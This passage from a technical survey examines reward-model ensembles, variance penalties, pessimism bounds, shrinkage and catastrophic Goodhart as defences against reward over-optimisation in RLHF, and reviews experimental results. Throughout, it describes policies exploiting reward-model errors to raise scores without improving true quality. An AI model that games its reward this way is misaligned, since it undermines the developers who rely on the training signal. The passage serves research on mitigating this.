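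Reward models trained on labels for single responses, such as whether a summary is factually correct, do not need this correction because the labels fix the zero point of the reward scale. Eisenstein and colleagues combine these models' scores without adjustment.

Another remedy is to normalise each model's scores after training, by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation over a sample of responses. Christiano and colleagues did this in 2017 before averaging the scores of an ensemble used to train agents on Atari games and simulated robots. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) calls the scale of such a model arbitrary and regularly resets the standard deviation of its scores to 0.05, a value chosen by trial because training was very sensitive to it. Normalisation gives λ a more stable meaning, and *What Makes a Reward Model a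 Good Teacher?* (2025) describes it as common practice when comparing reward models.

Calibrating each model across all prompts does not remove constants that vary from prompt to prompt. Suppose one model scores every answer about cooking two points higher than the other models do, and every answer about history two points lower. If the two subjects are equally common, its overall average already matches the others', and subtracting that average leaves both offsets in place. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove more generally that the expected disagreement on a prompt is the sum of a part due to the models' offsets for that prompt and a part due to errors on particular responses. Calibration across all prompts need not remove the offsets, but comparing two responses to the same prompt does.

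That suggests taking the variance of a difference. The developer picks a reference response y₀ for each prompt, perhaps one from the reference policy, and computes dᵢ = rᵢ(x, y) − rᵢ(x, y₀) for every model. The penalised score is then the mean of the dᵢ minus λ times their variance. With A as the reference, B's differences are 3.0, −0.7, −0.4, −0.1 and 0.2. Their mean is 0.4 and their variance is 1.78, so B scores −0.49 at λ = 0.5, while A scores zero by definition. The rule therefore picks A. Lowering all of the first model's scores by 3 points doesn't change this, because the constant cancels. Christiano and colleagues measured disagreement in a similar way when choosing which video clips to show people. They took the variance of the models' predicted preferences between two clips, which depend only on differences.

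Fund managers whose clients judge them against a market index also measure risk this way. Suppose a fund and its index both have a standard deviation of 15% and their returns have a correlation of 0.95. The difference between the returns then has a standard deviation of only 4.7%, because most of the movement is common to both. But investors can also measure absolute losses. Someone who loses 20% in a year when the index loses 22% has beaten the benchmark and is still poorer. Reward models trained on preferences have no equivalent of an absolute loss, so the data support only the relative measure.

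The choice of reference still matters. If the developer subtracts each model's average score for A and B, instead of its score for A alone, both responses have the same variance, 0.445. The penalty then cannot distinguish them at any λ, and B wins because its mean is higher. Comparing A and B shows only that the models disagree about the difference between them, which could be due to an error on either response. To attribute the disagreement to B, the developer needs more evidence, such as the models' scores for twenty ordinary responses to the same prompt. If the first model agrees with the others on all twenty and disagrees only on B, B is the likely source. It is therefore safer to subtract each model's average score over many reference responses than its score for any single one.

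### The cost of several models

Coste and colleagues argue that an ensemble takes less compute than the other way to get a more robust reward model, which is to use a bigger one. A bigger model requires compute-heavy pretraining, whereas an ensemble only requires fine-tuning an existing model several times. Their main reward models had 44 million parameters each, so an ensemble of five had 220 million, far fewer than the policy's 1.4 billion.

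When the reward models are as large as the policy, scoring each sampled response takes K passes through a large network, and PPO needs all K networks in memory. Five reward models with 7 billion parameters each, at two bytes per parameter, take up 70 gigabytes before the policy is loaded. Zhang and colleagues built ensembles of three models of this size and could use them for best-of-n sampling, but could not run PPO with three separate reward models.

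They compared the designs by counting parameters. Let M be the size of the main network, L that of the final layer that outputs the score, and A that of a low-rank adapter:

- K separate models need K(M + L) parameters.
- One shared network with K final layers needs M + KL.
- One shared network with K final layers and K adapters needs M + KL + KA.

For a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, L is only about 4,000, so extra final layers require almost no additional memory or computation. But the ensemble members share nearly all their parameters, which leaves them little room to differ. Adapters give them more room, but Zhang and colleagues found that adapters performed poorly on a network that had never learned to predict rewards. They therefore first trained the whole network with several final layers on one set of preferences, then trained the adapters on another.

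In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) gave a shared network of 1.3 billion parameters three final layers and used the worst-case rule. The policy did about as well as with three separate models, and the shared network needed one pass through the training data, compared with three for each separate model. To keep the members of such an ensemble from becoming too alike, *RewardUQ* penalises each member's final layers for moving away from their random starting weights.

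Other methods estimate uncertainty without separate ensemble members. In *Uncertainty Weighted Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, which Coste and colleagues cite for the penalty, Wu, Zhai and colleagues (2021) use dropout and report that it adds very little computation. They give uncertain examples less weight in training instead of subtracting the uncertainty from the reward.

A Bayesian final layer computes the variance from a formula. The network turns a response into a list of numbers z, and the score is a weighted sum of them. The method keeps a normal distribution over possible weights rather than a single set, which gives the score a variance of z′H⁻¹z. The matrix H starts as a multiple of the identity matrix and grows with every training pair, according to how the two responses in the pair differ. The variance is therefore small for responses whose features have often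 differed within training pairs. Hahami and colleagues list this design and ensembles as two practical options. They find the Bayesian layer especially interesting because its scores follow a normal distribution, and for normal scores their derivation gives exactly the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The method needs one pass through the network and one matrix-vector multiplication.

The lack of a fixed zero affects this method too. A feature that all responses to a prompt share cancels out of every training pair, so the data never reduce the uncertainty about its weight. That uncertainty adds to the variance of every score. Measuring from a reference again solves this. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) includes a reference vector in a penalty of this kind, so that the penalty reflects how far a response departs from those the model gave before reinforcement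 learning.

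## What could justify subtracting the variance?

Suppose a developer represents their beliefs about the true reward of each response as a probability distribution p(r), and wants the policy with the highest expected true reward after the KL penalty. The objective E[r] − β·KL is linear in r, so averaging over these beliefs replaces each uncertain reward with its mean, and the variance has no effect. A response that is certain to be worth 3 counts the same as one that is equally likely to be worth 1 or 5.

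Subtracting the variance needs a further reason. The developer may distrust the beliefs, want a guarantee against large losses, or suspect that the mean is too high for the responses that optimisation selects. All three are reasons for caution, but only distrust of the beliefs justifies subtracting the variance in particular, and only if the beliefs are normally distributed.

### Playing against an adversary

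Hahami and colleagues turn distrust into a game. An imaginary adversary may replace the developer's beliefs p with any other distribution Q, so as to make the expected reward low, but pays β·KL(Q ‖ p) for the change. The score of the response is the total at the adversary's best choice:

score = minimum over Q of { E_Q[r] + β·KL(Q ‖ p) }.

To find the minimum, let C be the average of e^(−r/β) under p, and let Q*(r) = p(r)·e^(−r/β)/C. This distribution moves probability from high rewards to low ones. Writing out the divergence between Q and Q* and rearranging gives

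E_Q[r] + β·KL(Q ‖ p) = β·KL(Q ‖ Q*) − β log C.

The last term does not depend on Q, and the divergence before it is zero when Q equals Q* and positive otherwise. The adversary therefore chooses Q*, and the score is

−β log E[ e^(−r/β) ].

Financial mathematicians call this expression the entropic risk measure. It is also the certainty equivalent of an investor with exponential utility and risk aversion 1/β. Economists use similar adversaries to model investors who distrust their own probabilities.

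If the beliefs are normal with mean μ and variance σ², the average of e^(−r/β) is e^(−μ/β + σ²/(2β²)), and the score becomes μ − σ²/(2β). This is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β). The adversary lowers the mean by σ²/β, but the penalty for doing so adds half of that back to the score.

The variance appears because the adversary incurs a penalty for each distortion of the beliefs. If the adversary could instead distort them without penalty up to a fixed KL distance κ, normal beliefs would give μ − σ√(2κ), which subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation rather than the variance.

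The other ensemble rules are limits of the same formula. When β is very large, the penalty on distortion is so high that the adversary doesn't change the beliefs, and the score is the mean. As β approaches zero, the penalty vanishes and the adversary puts all the probability on the lowest reward, which is the worst-case rule. For K reward models with equal weight, the exact score is never more than β log K above the lowest member's score. With five models and β = 0.1, the gap is at most 0.16 points, so under a weak KL penalty the exact formula is almost the worst-case rule.

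In this derivation, β weights both the penalty for moving the policy and the penalty for distorting the beliefs. Hahami and colleagues say that they set the two weights equal for simplicity and that a developer could choose them separately. Nothing in the argument shows that they ought to be equal. If they are, the λ values of 0.1 and 0.5 that Coste and colleagues used correspond to β = 5 and β = 1, and a developer who trains with β = 0.1 should use λ = 5.

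The developer also needs a way to obtain p. Using an ensemble means treating its members' scores as draws from the developer's beliefs, and the penalty helps only if the spread of those scores reflects the real uncertainty. Standard preference labels make this harder because they don't record how strongly an annotator prefers an answer. Hahami and colleagues suggest collecting labels that record confidence and training with a loss that rewards accurate probabilities, such as the Brier score. A small ensemble also makes the penalty imprecise. With five models, a penalty that should be 1 point is typically off by about 0.7.

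The same mathematics can produce a bonus for uncertainty. Suppose a response counts as "optimal" with a probability proportional to e^(r/β), and the policy should be the distribution of responses given that they are optimal. Averaging over the uncertain reward then gives each response a score of β log E[e^(r/β)], which equals μ + σ²/(2β) if beliefs about the reward are normally distributed. Because e^(r/β) grows steeply, a chance of a high reward outweighs an equal chance of a low one. At β = 1, the response worth either 1 or 5 scores 4.3 under this formula and 1.7 under the adversarial one.

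The sign of the variance term therefore depends on an assumption. The case for the adversarial version is that the policy behaves somewhat like an adversary during training, since it keeps moving towards responses that the reward models overrate.

### A lower bound on the true reward

A different argument, from offline reinforcement learning, is based on limiting how much the developer can lose. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, start from a case with several possible actions, each recorded a different number of times. The average of N noisy rewards has error variance proportional to 1/N, so actions with few recordings have the least reliable averages. Choosing the highest average tends to pick one of these actions.

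Suppose one action has a true reward of 1 and 100 recordings, and a hundred others each have a true reward of 0 and one recording. The noise in each recording has a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the hundred single recordings will be around 2.5, so the highest average almost always belongs to a worthless action. If the developer first subtracts three standard errors from every average, the good action scores about 0.7, and at least one of the others beats it only about 1% of the time.

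The general guarantee takes one line. Let m(y) be the estimated reward of a response and Γ(y) a margin wide enough that m(y) and the true reward r*(y) never differ by more than Γ(y), for any response. Let ŷ be the response with the highest lower bound m − Γ, and y* the response that is truly best. Then

r*(ŷ) ≥ m(ŷ) − Γ(ŷ) ≥ m(y*) − Γ(y*) ≥ r*(y*) − 2Γ(y*).

The first and last steps hold because the margin covers the error, and the middle step holds because ŷ has the highest lower bound. The loss is therefore at most twice the margin of the best response. Jin and colleagues prove this for sequences of actions, and Li, Ma and Srebro (2022), in *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓₚ Confidence Sets*, give a similarly short proof. The limit does not depend on the margins of bad responses, so a developer with good data on the best response can keep the loss small even if the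 data cover bad responses poorly.

This argument fails if the margin doesn't cover the error at ŷ. Suppose five models all give 10 to a response whose true reward is 2. The disagreement is zero, so the lower bound is 10, and the response beats a rival whose true reward is 9. Errors that the ensemble members share cause this kind of failure, and the argument doesn't limit the resulting loss.

The margin must also hold for every candidate at once, because the optimiser may find one where it fails. If errors are normally distributed, a margin of 1.6 standard deviations has a 95% chance of covering the error on a single response. To have the same chance of covering the errors on all of a thousand independent responses, the margin has to be 3.9 standard deviations, and for a million it has to be 5.3.

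These margins are multiples of a standard deviation. Jin and colleagues use the square root of a variance in their formula for linear models, and Li and colleagues do the same. A variance penalty gives uneven protection, with the least reliable lower bound where the models nearly agree. At λ = 0.5, a response on which the models' scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 loses 0.125 points, a quarter of a standard deviation. If the errors are normal with the same standard deviation as the scores, the lower bound holds about 60% of the time. It holds 84% of the time at a standard deviation of 2, and 99.9% at 6.

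Even the standard deviation of the scores is only a proxy for the error of their mean. If five models err independently, the variance of the mean's error is a fifth of a single model's, so the penalty is larger than necessary, but it is too small if the models err together.

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (a different Zhang from the one behind the adapter ensembles) derive a margin for a single reward model in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024). The margin resembles the standard deviation from a Bayesian final layer. With high probability, the learned and true rewards differ by at most b·√(z′M⁻¹z) plus a constant. Here z is again the response's list of numbers, M corresponds to H but grows with single training responses instead of pairs, and b depends on the data and the confidence level. The proof assumes an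 infinitely wide network. In practice the method drops the constant, which doesn't affect the ranking because it is the same for every response. However, the limit on the loss still includes twice the constant, however large it is.

In a simulation with a 13-billion-parameter gold model, this margin grew with the gap between the learned and gold scores. Disagreement among three smaller reward models followed the gap less closely, particularly on summaries, and adding two more models did not fix this. The margin is useful as a warning if it grows with the error, but the guarantee requires it to be larger than the error.

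Zhang and colleagues also argue that penalising each response separately is too pessimistic, because it assumes the worst plausible reward function for every response. There is only one true reward function, and it is unlikely to be the worst for all of them. Their method, AdvPO, instead looks for the single plausible reward function that gives the policy the lowest average reward relative to a set of reference responses. On summaries, judges preferred AdvPO to a policy trained with a separate penalty for each response in 67% of comparisons, and preferred the other policy in 30%. On dialogue, the figures were 36% and 24.5%. The reference responses probably account for much of this advantage, because AdvPO beat a version of itself without them by 74% to 17% on summaries.

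Theory also supports caution in best-of-n sampling. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proves that, in a model where the true reward is linear in normally distributed features, properly constructed pessimism strictly improves on choosing the highest score. This agrees with the offline results, which also depend on how well the developer constructs the penalty.

### The highest estimate is usually too high

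Even when the estimate for each option is right on average, the estimate for the chosen option can be too high on average, because choosing the highest estimate favours options whose errors happen to be positive. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* reports that if three options are all truly worth zero and the estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85. With thirty such options, it averages about 2.

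Real differences between the options weaken the effect. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to *The Optimizer's Curse*, give figures for three options with evenly spaced true values. When neighbouring values are one standard deviation of the error apart, the winner's estimate is 0.54 too high on average, and the best option wins 73% of the time. At three standard deviations, the estimate is 0.07 too high on average, and the best option wins 98% of the time.

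The statistician's blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) stresses that the curse makes estimates too optimistic but does not by itself make the decisions bad. If all the estimates are equally uncertain, lowering the highest one to a realistic level leaves it the highest. The choice can change only when some estimates are more uncertain than others, as they are with reward models.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is Bayesian. Before looking at the scores, the developer believes that true rewards vary around a mean m₀ with variance τ². The estimate m has an error with variance s². If both distributions are normal, the best estimate of the true reward after seeing m is

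m₀ + (m − m₀) · τ²/(τ² + s²).

This pulls every estimate towards m₀, and pulls harder when the error variance is large. Statisticians call it shrinkage. It differs from subtracting the variance, as an example with m₀ = 2 and τ² = 1 shows:

| Score m | Error variance s² | Shrunk estimate | m − 0.5·s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.25 | 4.40 | 4.88 |
| 5 | 4 | 2.60 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| 0 | 4 | 1.60 | −2.00 |
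| 0 | 0.25 | 0.40 | −0.13 |

Shrinkage does not change an average score but raises a low one. Of the two responses with a score of 0, it favours the one with the uncertain score, because an unreliable low score is weaker evidence that a response is bad. The variance penalty favours the response with the reliable score. As the error variance grows without limit, the shrunk estimate approaches 2, the value the developer would assume without any score, while the penalised score falls without limit.

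When s² is small compared with τ², shrinkage subtracts roughly s²·(m − m₀)/τ², which is a variance penalty with λ = (m − m₀)/τ². In the example, λ would be 3 for a score of 5, zero for a score of 2 and −2 for a score of 0. Optimisation concentrates on responses that score far above average, and among those with similar scores a variance penalty is a fair approximation to shrinkage. To keep matching shrinkage, however, λ would have to rise as training pushed the scores up, and developers keep it fixed.

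The remedy requires a prior. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) warn in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* that Bayesian estimates may be especially sensitive to the prior when the same data are used both to select the winner and to evaluate it. In best-of-n sampling, the developer can base the prior on how widely rewards vary across the reference policy's ordinary responses to the prompt, because all candidates come from that policy. But a policy that has trained for a long time writes kinds of responses that the reference policy hardly ever produced, and for these the prior is largely guesswork.

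Shrinkage can make estimates more accurate without improving the choices based on them. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had language models rewrite their own instructions, four versions at a time. The system kept the highest-scoring version if it beat the current instructions on a small set of test questions. With 16 questions, the measured advantage of that version over its group's average was 5.0 percentage points too high on average. Hu and Tang describe reward-model over-optimisation as the corresponding phenomenon in RLHF. Shrinkage brought the estimate within 0.6 points of the truth, but a Bayesian rule for accepting new versions did no better over whole runs than keeping whatever scored higher.

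*Valuing Winners* (2026) makes a similar distinction for randomised experiments, where the best correction depends on whether the experimenter wants an accurate estimate of the winner or wants to avoid choosing the wrong option. A developer training a policy mainly wants to avoid choosing the wrong one.

### Scores that are not normal

The adversarial argument leads to a variance penalty only when beliefs are normally distributed, and ensemble scores can be far from normal. Suppose five models score a response 3, 3, 3, 3 and 8. The mean is 4 and the variance is 4, so at λ = 0.5 the penalised score is 2.0. A response with five scores of 3 gets 3.0 and wins, even though four models score the two responses equally and the fifth scores the first response five points higher.

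The exact formula with β = 1, which corresponds to λ = 0.5, gives the first response 3.22 and ranks it higher. It can never lower a response's score because one model's score went up, since e^(−r/β) falls as r rises. The variance penalty can, because it keeps only the first two terms of a series:

μ − σ²/(2β) + κ₃/(6β²) − …

Here κ₃ is the average cubed deviation from the mean, which is positive when the unusual scores are high. In the example κ₃ is 12, so the third term adds 2 points, bringing the total back to 4.0. The next two terms take it to 3.8 and then 1.5, so adding a few corrections doesn't help when the disagreement is this large.

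The variance penalty can also be too small. Scores of 7, 7, 7, 7 and 2 have a mean of 6 and again a variance of 4, so the penalised score is 4.0, but the exact formula gives 3.58. The variance penalty subtracts 2 points from the mean for either response. The exact formula subtracts 0.8 when the outlying score is high and 2.4 when it is low, which is closer to what a cautious developer would want.

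Markowitz's rule has the same defect, as Borch showed with his lottery tickets. But the rule has a possible defence for reward models that it lacks for lottery prizes. If four models give a response a score of 3 and one gives it 8, the disagreement may be a sign that the response is unlike anything in the training data, in which case even 3 may be too high.

That defence is the empirical claim that, among responses with the same mean score, the true reward falls by about λ points for each unit increase in variance. If this is true, the penalty works whether or not the scores are normally distributed. The claim does not follow from the adversarial argument, the confidence bound or the correction for selection.

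### Rare, very large errors

Normal distributions make extreme values very improbable. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, examine what happens when extreme errors are more common. They write the learned score as the true reward plus an error and study how the reward and the error are distributed across the reference policy's responses. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t eventually falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−at), and light-tailed otherwise.

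A KL penalty can fail to prevent over-optimisation when scores are heavy-tailed. Suppose the probability of a score above t is 1/t³ for large t, so that one response in a billion scores above 1,000. A policy that gives such responses one time in a thousand raises its average score by at least a point, yet its KL divergence from the reference policy is only about 0.013 nats. With normally distributed scores and a standard deviation of 1, raising the average by a point requires a divergence of at least 0.5 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed score there are policies with an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. If the high scores come from errors, the true reward need not improve at all. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

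Light-tailed errors that are independent of the true reward do far less harm. With such errors, relaxing the KL penalty still raises the true reward without limit, provided the true reward is unbounded and also light-tailed.

To find out which case applies, Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models. Starling 7B-alpha's scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama model looked approximately normal. They also searched directly for high-scoring text, and the best they found scored only about two points above the average response. That text was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03. Scores for random text were more ambiguous, and a stronger search might find worse cases.

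If real errors have light tails, something else must explain the decline that Gao and colleagues observed. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors and true rewards are not independent. In one of their examples, true rewards are normal with standard deviation 1, and scores are accurate except for responses with a true reward between −1 and 1, where the errors are normal with standard deviation 2. Selecting for higher and higher scores then finds middling responses with large errors, because excellent responses with equally high, accurate scores are much rarer.

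The variance penalty is effective against a large error in a single model. At λ = 0.5, if four of five models agree and the fifth overrates a response by more than 2.5 points, the penalised score is lower than it would be without the error, so the policy is not rewarded for exploiting errors this large. The penalty does not correct an error that all five models share.

A separate problem arises if the developer's beliefs about a single response's reward have a heavy lower tail, meaning that the probability of very low rewards falls more slowly than exponentially. The average of e^(−r/β) is then infinite, and the adversary can drive the score down without limit. Mean minus variance may still be finite, but it no longer approximates the formula that justified it.

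The optimisation method also matters. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that best-of-n sampling avoids the severe form of catastrophic Goodhart for a broad class of heavy-tailed scores, because the expected highest score grows no faster than a power of log n. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) proposes favouring the highest-scoring candidates when the tail of the candidates' scores is light and choosing more conservatively when it is heavy.

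Hahami and colleagues recommend quantile-based rules for heavy-tailed beliefs. One such rule is conditional value at risk, which averages over a chosen fraction of the cases, taking the worst ones. For five models and a fraction of 40%, it averages the two lowest scores, so the scores 3, 3, 3, 3 and 8 get 3, the same as five scores of 3. Raising one model's score can never reduce the result, and multiplying all the scores by ten does not change the ranking.

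Such rules need many scores to account for rare outcomes. With five models, any fraction up to 20% gives the lowest score, just as the worst-case rule does. Hahami and colleagues mention an alternative by Dorka, who trained one reward model to predict a distribution of rewards for each response and then optimised the lower quantiles.

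## Does the penalty work when a larger model stands in for human judgement?

Coste and colleagues tested the variance penalty in a simulation devised by Gao and colleagues, in which a larger gold reward model stands in for human judgement. They found that the variance penalty prevented over-optimisation in best-of-n sampling and, when combined with a small KL penalty, in PPO. Plain averaging gave most of this benefit in best-of-n sampling but much less of it in PPO. The variance penalty has done less well in later experiments with larger models.

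### The simulation

The policy was a 1.4-billion-parameter language model from the open Pythia family. The prompts came from AlpacaFarm, a public collection of 52,000 instructions for RLHF research. The gold model was a 7-billion-parameter reward model that AlpacaFarm's developers had trained on human preferences. The policy wrote two responses to each of 46,000 prompts, and the one with the higher gold score was labelled as preferred. Because human annotators often disagree, Coste and colleagues made a second version of the dataset in which 25% of the labels were wrong.

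They trained five reward models at each of three sizes: 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters. These models predicted 60% to 75% of held-out labels correctly. As a baseline, they optimised the policy against each of the five models separately and averaged the results, so they were comparing the ensembles with a typical single model rather than the best one. A developer would have struggled to pick out the best one anyway, because among the 44-million-parameter models, the one with the highest validation loss resisted over-optimisation while others with lower losses did not.

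For best-of-n sampling, the policy generated 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which corresponds to a KL distance of about 8.4 nats. Generating and scoring them took roughly 700 hours on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. PPO ran for 3,000 steps, or 6,000 with the largest reward models, where the policy improved more slowly.

### Results for best-of-n sampling and PPO

Ensembles of 44-million-parameter reward models raised the final gold score in best-of-n sampling by about 30% over the single-model average when the labels were clean, and by about 75% when a quarter of the labels were wrong. These percentages are hard to interpret because a reward score has no natural zero. A rise from 0.4 to 0.7 is a gain of 75%, but adding one point to every score would make it a rise from 1.4 to 1.7, a gain of 21%.

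The three ways of combining the scores differed more in whether the gold score eventually fell. With noisy labels, plain averaging led to over-optimisation as n grew, while the variance penalty (λ = 0.5) and the worst-case rule did not. The runs with clean labels are weaker evidence, because Coste and colleagues found it difficult to produce over-optimisation without label noise in the range of n they could feasibly test.

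Under PPO without a KL penalty, the variance penalty and the worst-case rule reduced over-optimisation but did not stop it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 stopped it without noticeably lowering the gold score. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which led to a much lower final gold score because the policy could not move far enough from its starting point. When Coste and colleagues extended training to 10,000 steps with noisy labels and a coefficient of 0.01, the ensembles' gold scores stayed close to their best values.

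A KL coefficient of 0.01 gives very little protection by itself. If a response were overrated by one point, the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective would multiply its probability by e^100. Training stops long before the policy reaches that solution, but the ensemble must still have provided most of the protection. The values of λ that worked, 0.1 and 0.5, were far below the 50 that Hahami and colleagues' adversarial argument gives for this coefficient.

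During PPO, Coste and colleagues also tracked how much the five reward models disagreed. With noisy labels, the variance of their scores grew about 2.5 times when the policy optimised the mean, but only about 20% under a variance penalty with λ = 0.1. With clean labels, the variance started much lower, then almost tripled under the mean and rose only a little under the penalty. They conclude that averaging lets the policy exploit any one model that overrates its responses, and that the penalty prevents this. The growing disagreement under averaging supports that explanation. The low disagreement under the penalty is weaker evidence, because the penalty rewards the policy for low disagreement even on responses that all five models overrate.

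The results changed little with the details of the ensemble. Four reward models did about as well as five, though three did noticeably worse. Most values of λ tested gave similar results. The ensembles also kept their advantage when 35% of the labels were wrong, and when the reward models were almost as large as the policy.

### How much of the gain comes from averaging

An ensemble can help even without a penalty, because averaging five scores cancels some of their individual errors. Win rates make it possible to separate the two effects. For each prompt, Coste and colleagues compared the response chosen or written with an ensemble with the response from each single reward model, and counted how often the ensemble's response had the higher gold score. A win rate of 50% means that the ensemble brought no benefit. With 25% label noise, the results were:

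| Optimiser | Size of each reward model | Plain averaging | Variance penalty (λ = 0.5) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 7 million | 57.7% ± 1.4 | 61.3% ± 1.4 | 3.6 |
| Best-of-n | 44 million | 57.8% ± 1.3 | 58.2% ± 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Best-of-n | 1.3 billion | 72.3% ± 1.0 | 73.8% ± 0.8 | 1.5 |
| PPO | 7 million | 50.8% ± 3.4 | 59.0% ± 3.7 | 8.2 |
| PPO | 1.3 billion | 56.2% ± 3.5 | 63.1% ± 3.2 | 6.9 |

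In best-of-n sampling, averaging accounts for most of the benefit. With 44-million-parameter models, it provides 7.8 of the 8.2 percentage points by which the penalised ensemble's win rate exceeds 50%. The remaining 0.4 points could easily be chance, since a win rate measured on 1,000 prompts has a sampling error of up to 1.6 points. With 1.3-billion-parameter models, averaging provides 22.3 of the 23.8 points. The penalty's contribution is more noticeable only for the smallest reward models.

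The penalty matters much more in PPO than in best-of-n sampling. With 7-million-parameter models, averaging was barely better than using a single model, while the penalty won 59.0% of comparisons. With 1.3-billion-parameter models, averaging provided a little under half of the gain. The optimisers probably differ because of how they find high scores. Best-of-n sampling chooses among responses that the reference policy wrote, and an error in one of five models adds only a fifth of its size to the mean, so a better candidate often still wins. PPO keeps changing the policy in whatever direction raises the mean, so it can enlarge one model's error step by step.

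The standard deviations in the table measure how the win rate varied across the five single-model opponents. They look large next to the differences for PPO, but both ensemble policies faced the same opponents, and a strong opponent lowers both win rates. Some of the variation cancels when one win rate is subtracted from the other. But each row depends on one set of five reward models. If that set were unusual, all five comparisons would shift in the same direction, and the standard deviation would not reflect it. The best reason to trust the PPO result is that two separate sets of reward models, of very different sizes, gave similar differences.

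The worst-case rule won about as often as the variance penalty, so these win rates do not show that variance is the right thing to subtract. In PPO with 7-million-parameter models, the worst-case rule won 57.9% of comparisons, 1.1 points fewer than the variance penalty. In best-of-n sampling with 44-million-parameter models, it won 58.3%, against 58.2% for the penalty. Both rules lower the score of a response that only some of the reward models rate highly, and either seems to work.

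The tuning also helped the methods in a way that a developer training on human preferences could not copy, because that developer would have no gold score to consult. Coste and colleagues chose λ = 0.5 for best-of-n sampling because it gave the best gold score, and they chose each method's KL coefficient in their main PPO comparison the same way. With noisy labels, averaging did best with a coefficient of 0.1 and the other methods with 0.01. The choice of λ probably matters less than the choice of KL coefficient, because many values of λ worked.

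### Tests with larger models

Later studies mostly use the variance penalty as a baseline for a new method. Researchers have less reason to tune a baseline than their own method, which weakens any evidence against the penalty from a poor result. Even so, the results raise doubts about whether it prevents over-optimisation in larger models.

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, trained a 7-billion-parameter policy, Alpaca-7B, with PPO. The gold model, which stood in for human judgement, had 8 billion parameters and labelled 30,000 training examples. Each ensemble contained four reward models that differed only in random seed, and the reward models came in sizes of 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. Most of the baselines over-optimised. They report that ensembles reduced the problem but did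 not solve it, because several models may overrate the same unfamiliar response. They plot the penalty's gold scores as training curves without final figures, so it is hard to say how far it falls short.

Response length may help explain what went wrong. Under the variance penalty, responses grew almost to the maximum length the policy could generate, as they did under ordinary PPO with one reward model. They stayed shorter under the worst-case rule. If all four reward models preferred long answers, that would explain this, since a shared preference would not raise the variance.

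Dai and colleagues' method checks whether a response resembles the training data instead of whether the reward models agree. The reward model keeps its ability to predict text and learns how likely each next token (a word or part of a word) is in the preference data. If the policy chooses a token with a predicted probability below one in 10,000, the algorithm assigns it a very low value. To test the idea, they compared responses written during ordinary PPO with responses from the initial policy. Across three runs, the reward model agreed with the gold model on 72% to 76% of pairs when the PPO response contained no such tokens, but on only 58% to 62% when it did. Their method achieved the highest gold score with all three sizes of reward model, and the gold score kept rising during training.

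Zhang and colleagues, who developed AdvPO, used a 7-billion-parameter policy in their simulation. They reversed 30% of the labels and removed the KL penalty to make over-optimisation as severe as possible. The gold score fell under PPO but not under AdvPO. However, they trained a policy with the ensemble penalty only in a separate experiment, where the reward models learned from human preferences and GPT-4 and human annotators judged the responses. GPT-4 compared each pair in both orders, and three people voted whenever its two verdicts conflicted or the result was a tie.

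The penalised ensemble had three reward models with 3 billion parameters each, and the other methods had one model with 7 billion. Zhang and colleagues did not compare the ensemble directly with ordinary PPO, but two other methods faced both. One was AdvPO. The other subtracted a penalty from the score of the single 7-billion-parameter model, based on the margin that Zhang and colleagues derived from its final layer. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each method won and lost, on 200 dialogue prompts and 100 summaries:

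| Comparison | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| AdvPO against ordinary PPO | 31.0 to 20.0 | 75 to 18 |
| AdvPO against the penalised ensemble | 43.0 to 30.5 | 77 to 20 |
| Penalised single model against ordinary PPO | 33.5 to 27.0 | 50 to 30 |
| Penalised single model against the penalised ensemble | 39.5 to 31.0 | 64 to 26 |

AdvPO beat the ensemble by about the same margin as it beat ordinary PPO, and the penalised single model beat the ensemble by a somewhat larger margin. The penalised ensemble therefore seems to have done no better than PPO with one larger reward model and no variance penalty. This may be because the ensemble's reward models were smaller, since a 3-billion-parameter model probably predicts preferences less well than a 7-billion-parameter one. For a developer with a fixed amount of memory, though, the relevant comparison is between several smaller models and one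 larger one.

Low-rank adapters allow an ensemble to have more members without using smaller models. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) trains them with an extra term that increases their diversity, and separates the effect of the uncertainty penalty from that of the KL penalty. Zhang and colleagues tried two versions of this approach with five adapters, one following the original recipe and one using different random seeds, and reported the better result for each dataset. AdvPO won by 65.5% to 19% on dialogue and by 84% to 16% on summaries, larger margins than it had over the ensemble of separate models. Using adapters therefore did not close the gap with AdvPO in this test, although the method's developers might have tuned it better.

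### Later comparisons with plain averaging

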